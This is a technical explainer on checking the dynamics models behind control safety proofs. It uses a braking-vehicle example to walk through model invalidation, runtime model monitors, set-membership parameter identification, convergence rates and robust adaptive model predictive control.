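# Online identification and invalidation of assumed dynamics during deployment

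## Safety guarantees that hold only for an assumed model

A controller sets a machine's brakes, motors or valves many times a second. Engineers cannot prove directly that it will keep the machine out of danger, so they prove it for a dynamics model, which specifies which next states can follow from the current state and the input applied. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the model. Online identification and invalidation check the model while the machine runs. Identification narrows down which models are consistent with the sensor data, and invalidation shows that none of the models covered by the proof is consistent with it. Both methods come from control theory, but researchers now also use them in formal verification and in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its own controller by trial and error.

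### The conditional form of a guarantee

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the coming inputs, settles its future as far as the model can. For a vehicle on a straight road, speed and the distance to the next obstacle will do. The input u is whatever the controller sets. A transition is one step from a state to the next, and many models write it as

x′ = f(x, u, θ) + w

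Here x′ is the next state, θ stands for parameters that are not known exactly, and w is the disturbance, the part of the transition that the model does not explain. Two assumptions limit the transitions the model allows. The uncertainty set Θ contains the parameter values that the guarantee has to cover, and the disturbance bound limits w. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, point out that a Θ that is too large makes the controller over-cautious, while one that misses the true system may lead to unsafe behaviour. Some models use probabilities instead of hard bounds. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* by Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), the uncertainty set contains probability distributions over the next state, and a system is consistent with the model if its true distribution lies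 in the set after every possible history.

The safe set consists of the states that violate no safety constraint. A vehicle one metre from a wall and heading toward it at 20 m/s is still in this set, but it cannot stop in time. Safety proofs therefore rely on a smaller invariant set, which the system never leaves under a given controller, whichever model in the uncertainty set is true. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, define such a set for linear systems as one where every state satisfies the constraints and every successor state, under any admissible dynamics and disturbance, is also in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe for all time under those dynamics and disturbances.

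The guarantee is that the state stays in the safe set if the system starts in the invariant set, the true parameters lie in Θ, and every disturbance stays within its bound. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as a formula in which a property proved for a model, plus an assumption tying that model to the real system, implies the property for the real system. They reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and extracted 423 assumptions. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent sensing and perception, which they take as a sign that many papers assume good sensing without stating it.

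Practitioners openly state that their safety guarantees are conditional. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of distance rules for automated driving, splits the safety theorem in two and concentrates the proof effort on a lemma named "conditional safety". *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) states that safety conclusions remain conditional on dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions.

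When the machine's dynamics violate the assumptions of a safety proof, the machine may or may not crash, and the proof does not establish which will happen.

### A vehicle that has to stop

A small example makes the dependence concrete. A vehicle drives straight towards an obstacle, and in each step of 0.1 s its speed drops by

d = 0.1·θ·u + w

The brake command u lies between 0 and 1. The disturbance w is at most 0.05 m/s in either direction. The braking strength θ is unknown. The designers assume it lies between 6 and 9 m/s², but on ice it is 2 m/s².

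Suppose the designers guarantee that the vehicle stops within 33.3 m from 20 m/s. They get this number from the stopping-distance formula v²/(2θ), using the weakest brakes in the set (400/12 = 33.3) and ignoring disturbances. If w equals −0.05 at every step, which the assumptions permit, full braking reduces speed by 0.55 m/s per step instead of 0.6. The effective deceleration is then 5.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs 400/11 = 36.4 m to stop. The guarantee therefore requires a stronger assumption about disturbances than the one the designers stated. Disturbances that average to zero can still break it, because one that weakens braking early in the manoeuvre leaves the vehicle faster in the steps that follow.

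| Promise, at full braking from 20 m/s | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Stops within 33.3 m | θ at least 6 throughout, w never negative |
| Stops within 36.4 m | θ at least 6 throughout, w never below −0.05 |
| Never loses more than 0.95 m/s in one step | θ at most 9 throughout, w never above 0.05 |

The upper limit of 9 plays no part in the stopping distance. It matters to standing passengers, or to a car close behind.

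The invariant set for full braking follows from the second row. It contains every combination of speed v and remaining distance s with s at least v²/11. If speed falls evenly within each step, a step that removes at least 0.55 m/s covers no more distance than the reduction in v²/11. A vehicle doing 20 m/s at 35 m from the obstacle is in the safe set but not in the invariant set, so the guarantee does not cover it even if every assumption about it is true.

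Including ice in Θ would greatly increase the following distance the vehicle has to keep. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated RSS following distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second and a lead car that can brake at up to 1 g. If the following car can count on braking at 0.6 g or more, it has to keep 40.5 m. If it can count on only 0.05 g, the bottom of the range they use for ice, it has to keep 695.3 m. (The example's 2 m/s² is about 0.2 g, so its ice is comparatively mild.) They propose dividing the operating conditions into many narrow regions, proving safety within each, and having the vehicle select the region it is in. The proofs stay tight, but the guarantee then depends on the vehicle selecting the right region while driving.

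### How the condition fails

The simplest failure is a parameter outside its assumed range. If the road is icy and θ is 2, the vehicle needs about 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, even without disturbances.

A disturbance can also exceed its bound when the brakes work as well as the designers assumed. On a 5.1 per cent downhill gradient, gravity reduces braking by 0.05 m/s per step, which equals the bound. A steeper hill, or the same hill with a tailwind, would exceed it.

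The third kind is a change of structure or a change over time. If the brakes respond three steps late, d depends on an old command, no value of θ makes the equation right, and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s covers an extra 6 m before it starts to slow. Koopman and colleagues give examples of changes over time: brakes that fade as they overheat, a puddle splashing onto the brake rotor, and a road that ices over in the middle of the manoeuvre. A stopping-distance proof that assumes friction stays at its initial value fails when the road ices over, even if the initial measurement was perfect.

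Whether variation over time counts as a mismatch depends on the proof. Wang and Axehill let the dynamics and the disturbance change arbitrarily within their sets at each step, so their set stays invariant when a parameter varies inside Θ. Many estimation methods, however, estimate a single fixed parameter value. If θ drifts between 6 and 9 as the brakes warm up, the 36.4 m guarantee still holds, but an estimator that assumes θ is constant may find no value that fits the data.

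The three kinds are hard to tell apart in data, although they are easy to distinguish in theory. A drop of 0.2 m/s under full braking fits θ = 2 with no disturbance and θ = 6 with a disturbance of −0.4 equally well. The drop shows that the two assumptions cannot both hold, but finding out which failed takes further evidence.

### Which models remain, and whether any does

Identification and invalidation can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for one step and loses 0.70 m/s. Since w is at most 0.05 in either direction, θ must lie between 6.5 and 7.5, so identification narrows the set of candidates from [6, 9] to [6.5, 7.5]. If the vehicle had lost only 0.20 m/s, θ would have to lie between 1.5 and 2.5, which is entirely outside [6, 9], so the observation would invalidate the whole uncertainty set. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems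 via Abstraction* (2020) states the general test as a search for states, disturbances and noise values that would let the model reproduce the recorded outputs. If the search has no solution, the model is invalidated.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents a learning method that starts with a finite collection of models, each with its own safety proof. The method permits only actions that are safe under every remaining model and deletes a model as soon as an observed transition contradicts it, so the restrictions on the learner loosen as models are removed. The safety argument still depends on an assumption about the dynamics, namely that at least one model in the collection is accurate.

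A monitor is a program that performs such checks during operation. A model monitor compares transitions with the model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes one that takes the previous sensor sample as the starting state, runs the verified model forward, and checks whether the new sample is among the possible results. An outcome monitor instead checks whether the harm has occurred or is approaching.

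A model monitor and a monitor that detects only collisions can disagree whether the vehicle brakes worse or better than assumed. If the vehicle brakes fully on ice from 20 m/s, 36.4 m from the obstacle, its speed after the first 0.1 s step is 19.8 m/s. The assumptions allow at most 19.45 m/s, so a model monitor can raise the alarm at that point. A collision monitor raises it after two seconds, when the vehicle hits the obstacle at 16 m/s. If the vehicle instead has unusually good tyres, with θ = 10, its speed drops by 1.0 m/s in the first step. This refutes the model, but the vehicle stops in 20 m, well within the guaranteed stopping distance.

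Some monitors test only the part of the model that the safety proof uses. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a barrier certificate. This is a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next. In their method, an alarm means that the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the system is predicted to enter an unsafe state soon. Operators who take every alarm to mean an imminent crash will soon distrust the monitor. If they ignore alarms because nothing has crashed, they are relying on a safety proof that may no longer apply.

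### Residuals, false alarms and delays

Most monitors start from the residual, which is the observed next state or measurement minus the one the model predicted. With θ = 7.5 as the working value, the model predicts a speed of 19.25 m/s after one step of full braking from 20 m/s. On ice, the observed speed is 19.8 m/s, so the residual is 0.55 m/s. The parameter range and disturbance together account for at most 0.20 m/s, so the assumed model cannot produce this residual.

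*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) defines the model error in this way but keeps only the part that endangers safety. It describes the safe set with a function h that is non-negative inside the set. The loss is the amount by which h at the observed state falls below h at the predicted state, or zero if it does not fall below. If this loss never exceeds the controller's margin, a system that starts safe stays safe.

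A false alarm is an alarm raised when the model is correct. In the example, a threshold of 0.20 at full braking gives no false alarms as long as the bounds are true, but a threshold of 0.10 would give one for a vehicle with θ = 6, which is in Θ. Where disturbances are random and have no hard limit, some false alarms are unavoidable, and designers have to state their probability and the period it covers. At ten checks a second, a one-in-a-thousand chance per check means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Kurečka and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm over a run of any length must stay below the chosen level.

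A missed detection is a mismatch that raises no alarm, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the mismatch to the alarm. Both depend on how the vehicle is driven as well as on the monitor. If the vehicle rolls onto ice, coasts for three seconds and then brakes hard, the alarm comes 3.1 s after the mismatch began, even though the monitor needed only one informative step. If the vehicle never brakes, the monitor may never raise an alarm.

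### What observations can and cannot settle

No number of observed transitions can confirm a model for states and inputs that have not occurred, although one transition can be enough to refute it. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) face this problem in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, where they try to identify models whose verified properties also hold for the real system. A property carries over only if the model accounts for every deviation between the two in infinitely many possible operating cases, and the measurements cover finitely many. They can still bound the probability that an unseen case falls outside the model, but the bound applies to new cases that arise in the same way as the measured ones, which excludes a first encounter with ice.

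Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) accept the same limit for monitors in *Alignment Monitoring*. They argue that, without assumptions about the environment, a track record supports conclusions about how well the model has fitted so far and little beyond that. Zheng and Bennett made the same point about groundwater models in 1995, writing that they "can only be invalidated" (quoted in *Modeling the Uncertainty in Complex Engineering Systems*). Control engineers call a model "unfalsified" if the data so far have not contradicted it.

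The braking example shows that a model's survival can be weak evidence that it is correct. While the vehicle coasts, u is 0 and the drop in speed equals w, regardless of θ. A minute of coasting produces 600 transitions, all of which are consistent both with θ between 6 and 9 and with ice. Light braking is not much more informative. At u = 0.1, a drop of 0.05 m/s fits both θ = 6 with w = −0.01 and θ = 2 with w = 0.03. The data lack excitation, meaning that inputs and states do not vary enough to reveal the unknown parameter.

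Gentle braking reveals even less about grip on a real road than in the example, where θ scales every brake command and ice therefore weakens even gentle braking a little. Real tyres slow a car on ice much as they do on dry asphalt until the braking reaches the limit of grip. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that the available friction can generally be observed only at the limits of grip. Researchers have tried to infer it earlier, from how slip grows with force when forces are small, but those estimates are noisy and do not always track friction from one surface to another. A careful driver, human or automatic, can therefore drive a long way without learning whether the car could stop in an emergency.

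The remedy is to test the assumed model actively. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might apply its brakes occasionally to check that their capability has not changed, and one version of Fulton and Platzer's learner prioritizes actions that would rule out a candidate model. In the example, one step of full braking determines θ to within ±0.5 m/s². The safety of that step depends on how close the car behind is and on the value of θ, which the test is meant to measure.

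## Finding the set of models that fit the data when noise is bounded

Set-membership identification keeps exactly those parameter values that could have produced every recorded transition with disturbances inside the assumed bound. Dimitri Bertsekas wrote his 1971 doctoral thesis on control when uncertain quantities are known only to lie in given sets, and Fogel and Huang applied this description of uncertainty to system identification with bounded noise in 1982.

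### The membership set

Take a linear system with unknown matrices A and B, in which the next state is Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ. If zₜ lists the state and the input together, and θ is the matrix that puts A and B side by side, this becomes

xₜ₊₁ = θzₜ + wₜ

For a candidate value θ̂, the residual xₜ₊₁ − θ̂zₜ is the disturbance that must have occurred in that step if θ̂ is the truth. A candidate whose residual lies outside the disturbance bound W is refuted. The candidates that survive T transitions form the membership set:

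Θ_T = { θ̂ in Θ : xₜ₊₁ − θ̂zₜ lies in W for every t from 0 to T − 1 }

The set of models that fit the data is the intersection of Θ with one set per transition, so new transitions can shrink it but never enlarge it. It contains the true parameters if Θ does and every disturbance stays within the bound. Li and colleagues note in their analysis of uncertainty sets for linear systems that this holds even if the disturbances are not random.

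Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for two steps and loses 0.72 and then 0.76 m/s. The first drop allows a braking strength θ between 6.7 and 7.7, and the second allows 7.1 to 8.1, so the membership set is their intersection, [7.1, 7.7]. Coasting for any length of time would leave this set unchanged. One transition at brake command u limits θ to an interval of half-width 0.5/u, which is ±1 at half braking and ±5 at one-tenth braking.

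### Computing the set for a linear system

With several unknown parameters, the interval becomes a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Li, Shi and Shi (2025), in *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems*, handle each row of θ separately, which means one polytope for each component of the state:

1. Start with a polytope of possible values for each row, taken from prior knowledge of the system.
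2. Record zₜ and the state that follows it.
3. For each row, write two inequalities. The predicted component may exceed the observed one by at most the disturbance bound, and may fall short of it by at most the same amount. Together they leave a strip between two parallel planes.
4. Intersect the polytope with the strip.
5. Delete redundant inequalities. A linear program searches for a point that satisfies all the others and violates the one under test. If there is none, that inequality can go.
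6. Return to step 2 with the next transition.

For a system with four states and two inputs, this means four polytopes in six dimensions instead of one in 24. The result is exact if the disturbance bound limits each component separately. For any other shape of W, the algorithm replaces W with the box around it, so the resulting set is somewhat too large.

A second unknown in the braking example shows the geometry. Suppose the road has a constant gradient of unknown steepness, which slows the vehicle by 0.1·c in each step whatever the brakes do:

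d = 0.1·θ·u + 0.1·c + w

A drop of 0.78 m/s under full braking limits the model to the strip where θ + c lies between 7.3 and 8.3. A drop of 0.03 m/s while coasting limits it to the strip where c lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The two strips overlap in a parallelogram, in which θ ranges from 6.5 to 8.5. Coasting helps by separating the effect of the hill from that of the brakes.

### Cheaper outer approximations

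The polytope can gain faces as the vehicle drives, but the time available for each update stays the same, so engineers often replace the polytope with an outer approximation. *Simple Approximations of Semialgebraic Sets and their Applications to Control* (2015) describes the usual choice as the smallest set in some simple family of shapes that is guaranteed to contain the original set. The approximation still contains the true parameters, but it also includes some models that the data have ruled out.

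The simplest family consists of polytopes with fixed face directions, so a new transition can only move the faces inward. An upright rectangle around the parallelogram above has twice the parallelogram's area and includes models that the data rule out. For example, its corner at θ = 8.5 and c = 0.8 predicts a drop of 0.93 m/s under full braking. The observed drop was 0.78 m/s, so the error is 0.15 m/s, which exceeds the bound of 0.05 m/s.

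Musavi, Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated pendulum with two unknown parameters in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026). The exact membership set needed about 3,500 transitions and 187 seconds of computation on their computer to reach a relative width of one part in 10,000. A polytope with fixed face directions needed 4,500 transitions but only 17 seconds. At a time step of 0.01 s, 3,500 transitions are 35 seconds of motion, so the exact computation could not have kept up with a real pendulum.

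An ellipsoid needs even less storage, only a centre and a matrix. The smallest ellipse around the parallelogram has 1.57 times its area. The part of an ellipsoid that lies inside a strip is not itself an ellipsoid, so at every update the algorithm has to fit a new ellipsoid around what remains, and this can readmit models that the data had already ruled out.

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments. It can represent the parallelogram exactly, but its intersection with the next strip is usually not a zonotope and has to be enclosed in a new one. *Zonotope-based Set-membership Parameter Identification of Linear Systems with Additive and Multiplicative Uncertainties* (2017) gives a formula for the enclosing zonotope. Let p be the old centre and H the matrix of its segments, and suppose the new data restrict Φᵀθ to within σ of d. For any matrix Λ, the new centre is p + Λ(d − Φᵀp),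 and the new segments are (I − ΛΦᵀ)H together with Λσ. Every update adds segments, so the algorithm has to merge some of them from time to time, which enlarges the set.

The one-parameter example shows how much precision the formula loses. After the first braking step, the interval [6.7, 7.7] has a half-width of 0.5. The second step has Φ = 0.1, d = 0.76 and σ = 0.05. The exact intersection has a half-width of 0.3, but the formula gives an interval with a half-width of 0.5 for every Λ between 0 and 10. A single parameter doesn't require a zonotope, but the example shows that an outer approximation can fail to shrink after an informative observation.

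An advantage of zonotopes is that a linear map followed by a shift turns one zonotope into another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) uses this property to apply the update rule of an ordinary recursive estimator to a whole set of parameter values.

Discarding data also saves time. Li, Shi and Shi keep a transition only if one of its two planes cuts deeply enough into the current polytope. Ignoring the others is safe because leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the set. Each transition they keep removes at least a fixed share of the volume. If the threshold lies halfway between the polytope's edge and its centroid, their formula gives a minimum share of 11 per cent for two parameters but only 0.6 per cent for six. They prove that the volume still goes to zero, but a long, thin set can also have a small volume, so they need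 a further condition on the inputs to prove that the set shrinks to a single point.

### How it differs from a least-squares confidence region

Least squares, the standard method of estimation, picks the single θ̂ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Statisticians then construct a region around it that contains the true value with a chosen probability. For the drops of 0.72 and 0.76 m/s, the estimate is 7.4. If the disturbances are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, a 90 per cent interval runs from about 7.06 to 7.74. The membership set [7.1, 7.7] is slightly narrower and is certain to contain the true value as long as the bound holds. It doesn't single out a best estimate, because every value in it is consistent with the data.

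In larger problems, least-squares regions are often wider than necessary because their derivation uses general inequalities with conservative constants. However, least squares does not need a hard bound on the noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will eventually exceed any limit the designers assume, and the membership set then loses its guarantee. Li and colleagues therefore prefer least-squares regions when disturbances are unbounded.

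### A bound that is slightly too small

The membership set is guaranteed to contain the true model only if every disturbance stays within the bound. For example, if the true braking strength is 7.4 and the third disturbance is 0.07 m/s, above the assumed limit of 0.05 m/s, the set will exclude 7.4.

| Step of full braking | Actual disturbance | Observed drop | θ allowed by this step | θ still possible |
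|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.72 | 6.7 to 7.7 | 6.7 to 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 7.1 to 8.1 | 7.1 to 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 7.6 to 8.6 | 7.6 to 7.7 |

The final set is non-empty but does not contain 7.4, and nothing in the calculation indicates this. The identification appears to have gone very well, since the set's width has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

The error matters for safety. A controller that uses the new set and allows for disturbances of −0.05 would calculate a maximum stopping distance of 28.2 m from 20 m/s, but the actual brakes may need 29.0 m under the same disturbances. With the wider set from step 2, it would have calculated 30.3 m, which is enough for the vehicle to stop.

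More full braking would probably expose the mistake. Any disturbance below −0.03 produces a drop inconsistent with every value in [7.6, 7.7], which leaves the set empty and proves that at least one assumption is false. If the later disturbances are spread evenly within the bound, each step of full braking has a one-in-five chance of producing such a drop. If the vehicle goes back to coasting, the wrong set can remain indefinitely.

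Least squares handles this bad observation better. Its estimate moves to 7.63, and the 90 per cent interval, still calculated with the wrong bound, runs from about 7.36 to 7.91 and contains the true value. The bad observation has a weight of one third, which falls as more data arrive, whereas an intersection permanently excludes any value that a single observation rules out.

Assuming a generous noise bound as a precaution keeps the true model in the set but limits how much the vehicle can learn. The size of this effect depends on the inputs.

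### Excitation and tight bounds

Membership sets do not shrink to a point on just any data. Most proofs require persistent excitation, which means that there is a window length m and a number β > 0 such that, in every window of m consecutive steps,

(1/m) Σ zₜzₜᵀ ⪰ β²I

This means that the average squared component of zₜ in any direction in the space of states and inputs is at least β². So if a candidate row of θ differs from the true row by δ, in any direction, its prediction must be wrong by at least βδ at some step in every window.

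Constant full braking fails this condition when the gradient is unknown. The data constrain only the sum θ + c, so strong brakes on a downhill road look the same as weak brakes on an uphill one. Alternating between full braking and coasting satisfies the condition, with β ≈ 0.044.

Good control tends to reduce excitation, because a controller that holds a steady speed produces nearly the same zₜ at every step. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems with Disturbances* (Xu and Li, 2024) notes that guaranteeing excitation with certainty is often hard to combine with other design goals. A common remedy is to add a small random perturbation to each command. The excitation condition then holds with high probability, which is enough for the newer proofs.

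The other usual requirement is a tight disturbance bound. For every ε > 0, there must be a positive probability that the disturbance comes within ε of its upper limit, and likewise for its lower limit. In the vehicle example, if the true value is 7.4, the candidate 7.6 predicts a drop 0.02 m/s too large under full braking. Its residual leaves the allowed range only when the disturbance is below −0.03, which is within 0.02 of the lower limit. If the disturbance never gets that low, no amount of data will refute 7.6.

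An assumed bound that is too large has the same effect. Li, Shi and Shi show that if it exceeds the true bound by Δ, the set ends up within a distance Δ/β of the true parameters and may shrink no further. Suppose the vehicle's disturbances never exceed 0.03 m/s and the designers assume 0.05. With full braking at every step, β is 0.1, so the set stops at 7.4 ± 0.2. The designers lose precision this way, but they can lose the guarantee if the assumed bound is too small.

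### How fast the set shrinks

Under these two conditions, the braking example shows how quickly the error shrinks. If disturbances are spread evenly over the allowed range, each step of full braking has probability δ of refuting a candidate that is wrong by δ (for δ up to 1). A candidate that is wrong by 0.01 therefore survives about 100 steps on average, and one that is wrong by 0.001 survives about 1,000. The remaining error after T steps is thus proportional to 1/T.

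One full stop from 20 m/s supplies 27 transitions. With these data, the membership set has an expected width of 0.07, and the 90 per cent least-squares interval is about 0.18 wide. After a hundred such stops, the set's expected width falls to 0.0007, but the interval narrows only to 0.018 because averaging reduces errors in proportion to 1/√T.

Proving this for dynamical systems took a long time. Earlier analyses mostly treated the sequence zₜ as given in advance, but in a dynamical system each state contains the effects of past disturbances. Li and colleagues published the first bound for a finite number of samples in 2024. Their proof divides the data into blocks, bounds the probability that some block lacks excitation, and bounds the probability that a badly wrong candidate still fits all the data when every block has enough excitation. With n states and k inputs, the diameter of the set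 is at most of the order n^1.5·(n + k)²/T, up to logarithmic factors, for disturbances such as uniform or truncated Gaussian noise. The corresponding least-squares error is of the order √(n + k)/√T.

Doubling the number of states and inputs multiplies the first expression by about 11 and the second by 1.4. The authors suspect that the first expression's steep growth is an artifact of their proof, since the sets scaled much better in simulations with growing numbers of states. In a simulation of the longitudinal flight of a Boeing 747, the membership sets were smaller than the 90 per cent least-squares regions and shrank faster.

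This first result requires the same tight limit on every component of the disturbance. Xu and Li give the example of a power grid where disturbances differ in size because some sites have far more wind or solar capacity than others. They extend the analysis to any convex disturbance set and find that the rate depends on the set's shape. For uniform noise on a set with flat faces, the rate is still 1/T. For uniform noise on a ball in n dimensions, it is T^(−2/(n+1)), which equals the least-squares rate at n = 3 and is slower for larger n. Their bound may again be pessimistic, because in their Boeing simulation noise on the ball gave only slightly worse results than noise on a shape with flat faces.

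*System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (Zeng, Yu and Ozay, 2025) proves that no method can improve on the 1/T rate for stable linear systems that have no inputs and whose noise is bounded, with a finite probability density near its limits. The proof is based on how well an observer could distinguish two systems whose parameters differ by ε. With Gaussian noise, the statistical distance between their trajectories grows like Tε², so the observer needs on the order of 1/ε² samples. With bounded noise, the distance can grow as fast as Tε, because some observations are possible under one system and impossible under the other, and on the order of 1/ε samples are both necessary and sufficient.

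They also prove that, for systems with a single state, the error of ordinary least squares still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T when the noise is bounded, because the method doesn't use the bounds. Two simple hybrids fix this. One computes the least-squares estimate and, if it falls outside the membership set, moves it to the nearest point in the set. The other minimizes the squared residuals over the membership set. In simulations of a four-state system, both combined the low error of least squares on short records with the faster rate on long ones.

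### Nonlinear systems

The algorithm needs a model that is linear in its unknown parameters, but the system itself can be nonlinear. In xₜ₊₁ = θφ(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ, the function φ can contain sines, products or powers of the state, and each transition still gives two flat planes per row of θ. Musavi and colleagues prove the 1/T rate for such systems if φ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents it around every point, and if the random inputs and disturbances do not consist only of isolated values. Equations of motion for pendulums and drones qualify. In their pendulum test, least squares needed about 160,000 transitions to reach the precision that the exact membership set reached with 3,500. This comparison favours least squares, because they measured its actual error, which is unknown during deployment, but used the full width of the membership set.

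The preliminary version, *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2024), gives the reason for the condition. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so a parameter cannot have an effect in one region and none in another, though this is possible with non-analytic functions. In a counterexample from the 2026 paper, one term of the dynamics is zero until the state exceeds 4, but inputs of at most 2 and disturbances of at most 1 never take the state beyond 3. The estimate of the other parameter converges, but the uncertainty about this term's parameter does not shrink, however long the system runs. Similarly, a vehicle whose tyres never approach the limit of grip provides little information about parameters that matter only near that limit.

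### Learning the disturbance bound

A noise bound that is too small or too large does harm, so the bound is worth estimating as well. One can find each candidate model's largest residual in the data and take the smallest of these values, which is the smallest bound under which at least one model fits the data. Li and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true bound from below, so using it directly could exclude the true parameters.

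In the three braking steps, the speed drops of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.81 m/s fit θ = 7.65 with no residual larger than 0.045 m/s. The estimated bound is therefore 0.045 m/s, which is too low because one disturbance was 0.07 m/s and the fitted parameter absorbed part of it. The third step gave no warning for the same reason, since 0.045 m/s is within the assumed bound of 0.05 m/s.

Li and colleagues enlarge the learned noise bound by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. With the enlarged bound, the set contains the true parameters with a chosen probability and still shrinks at the rate 1/T, with a somewhat worse dependence on the number of states. In the Boeing simulation, the enlarged bound approached the true one from above. However, the margin depends on the strength of the excitation and on how often disturbances come close to their limit, so the method replaces the assumption of a known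 noise bound with assumptions about these two quantities. The proof also assumes that all disturbances come from the same distribution, so it does not guarantee that a bound learned in calm weather will hold in a storm.

*Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) builds membership sets for random noise of unbounded size. The sets still converge to the true parameters, but the guaranteed rate is only 1/√N for N samples, which is slower than the rate for bounded noise.

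## Controlling a system while the set of possible models shrinks

A robust adaptive controller uses the membership set while the system is running. It plans for every model still in the set, so its plans become less cautious as new data rules out models. The safety proof must hold even though the set changes at every step.

### Planning with a tube

In model predictive control, the controller plans the next N inputs, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. A plan produces one predicted trajectory under a single exact model, but many under a set of models with bounded disturbances. The controller encloses these trajectories in a tube, which is a sequence of sets, one per future step. Each set contains every state the system could reach at that step under any model in the uncertainty set and any allowed disturbance.

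A plan is admissible if every state in the tube satisfies the constraints and the last set of the tube lies in a terminal set. The terminal set is invariant under some simple controller, so the system can continue safely when the plan ends. For the vehicle that has to stop, the simple controller is full braking, and the terminal set is its invariant set, s ≥ v²/11.

A controller is recursively feasible if, whenever an admissible plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. Without this property, a controller could follow admissible plans into a state from which no admissible plan exists.

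### One cycle of robust adaptive control

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 36.4 m from the obstacle, with a braking strength θ between 6 and 9 m/s². The designers want it to brake as little as safety allows. At this distance there is almost no slack, so the first input is full braking. The next cycle runs as follows:

1. Observe. The speed is now 19.30 m/s, a drop of 0.70, and 34.4 m remain.
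2. Cut the parameter set. The drop is possible only if θ lies between 6.5 and 7.5.
3. Recompute the tube. Full braking now removes between 0.60 and 0.80 m/s per step, where the old set allowed 0.55 to 0.95. The terminal set grows to s ≥ v²/12.
4. Optimise. The controller looks for the plan with the least braking and finds that it can release the brakes for one step. In the worst case the vehicle is then doing 19.35 m/s with 32.5 m left, and it needs 31.2 m to stop. Under the old set it would have needed 34.0 m.
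5. Apply the first input, which is to release the brakes for 0.1 s, and start again.

The tubes for continued full braking show the effect of the update:

| Steps after the start | Speed predicted at the start (m/s) | Speed predicted after one step (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.05 to 19.45 | 19.30 (measured) |
| 2 | 18.10 to 18.90 | 18.50 to 18.70 |
| 3 | 17.15 to 18.35 | 17.70 to 18.10 |

These tubes widen at every step because the plan consists of fixed inputs. Most schemes plan corrections v to a feedback law instead, so that u = Kx + v, and the feedback pulls the possible trajectories together. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, use copies of one fixed polytope as the sets of the tube, shifted and scaled. The scale r follows

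r₊ = (ρ + ηL)·r + d̄ + η·g(x, u)

Here ρ is the factor by which the feedback contracts deviations in one step, η is the width of the parameter set, and L bounds how much a parameter error can weaken that contraction. The constant d̄ accounts for disturbances, and g measures how strongly a parameter error acts at the planned state and input. Reducing η therefore narrows the tube because it strengthens the contraction and reduces the error added at each step.

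The whole tube has to satisfy the constraints, but the optimiser usually minimises an objective computed along a single trajectory, predicted with a best estimate of the parameters. A poor estimate can make the control inefficient without making it unsafe.

### The argument for recursive feasibility

Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, prove recursive feasibility in a few lines. The argument has four premises:

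1. The true parameters lie in the first set and every disturbance stays within its bound. The next measured state then lies in the first predicted set of the tube.
2. Each new parameter set lies inside the previous one. The old tube therefore contains every trajectory that the new set allows under the same plan.
3. The controller can reuse the old plan. It drops the input it has just applied and keeps the other N − 1, which still satisfy the constraints.
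4. The terminal set is invariant under every model in the parameter set. The shortened plan lacks one input at the end, and the terminal controller supplies it without leaving the terminal set.

If an admissible plan exists at the start, one therefore exists at every later step. The optimiser can always fall back on the old plan if it doesn't find a better one. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 35 m from the obstacle, has no admissible plan to start with while θ could still be as low as 6, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

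### Testing the premises

The first premise fails on ice. One step of full braking leaves the speed outside the tube, and the theorem no longer guarantees an admissible plan. A program can at least detect this failure, because the parameter set becomes empty.

A set that is wrong but not empty is more dangerous. A controller that relies on the wrong set [7.6, 7.7] from the earlier example accepts plans that delay full braking too long. If every later disturbance is −0.05, the first step of full braking empties the set and exposes the error, but by then the vehicle is 0.8 m too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

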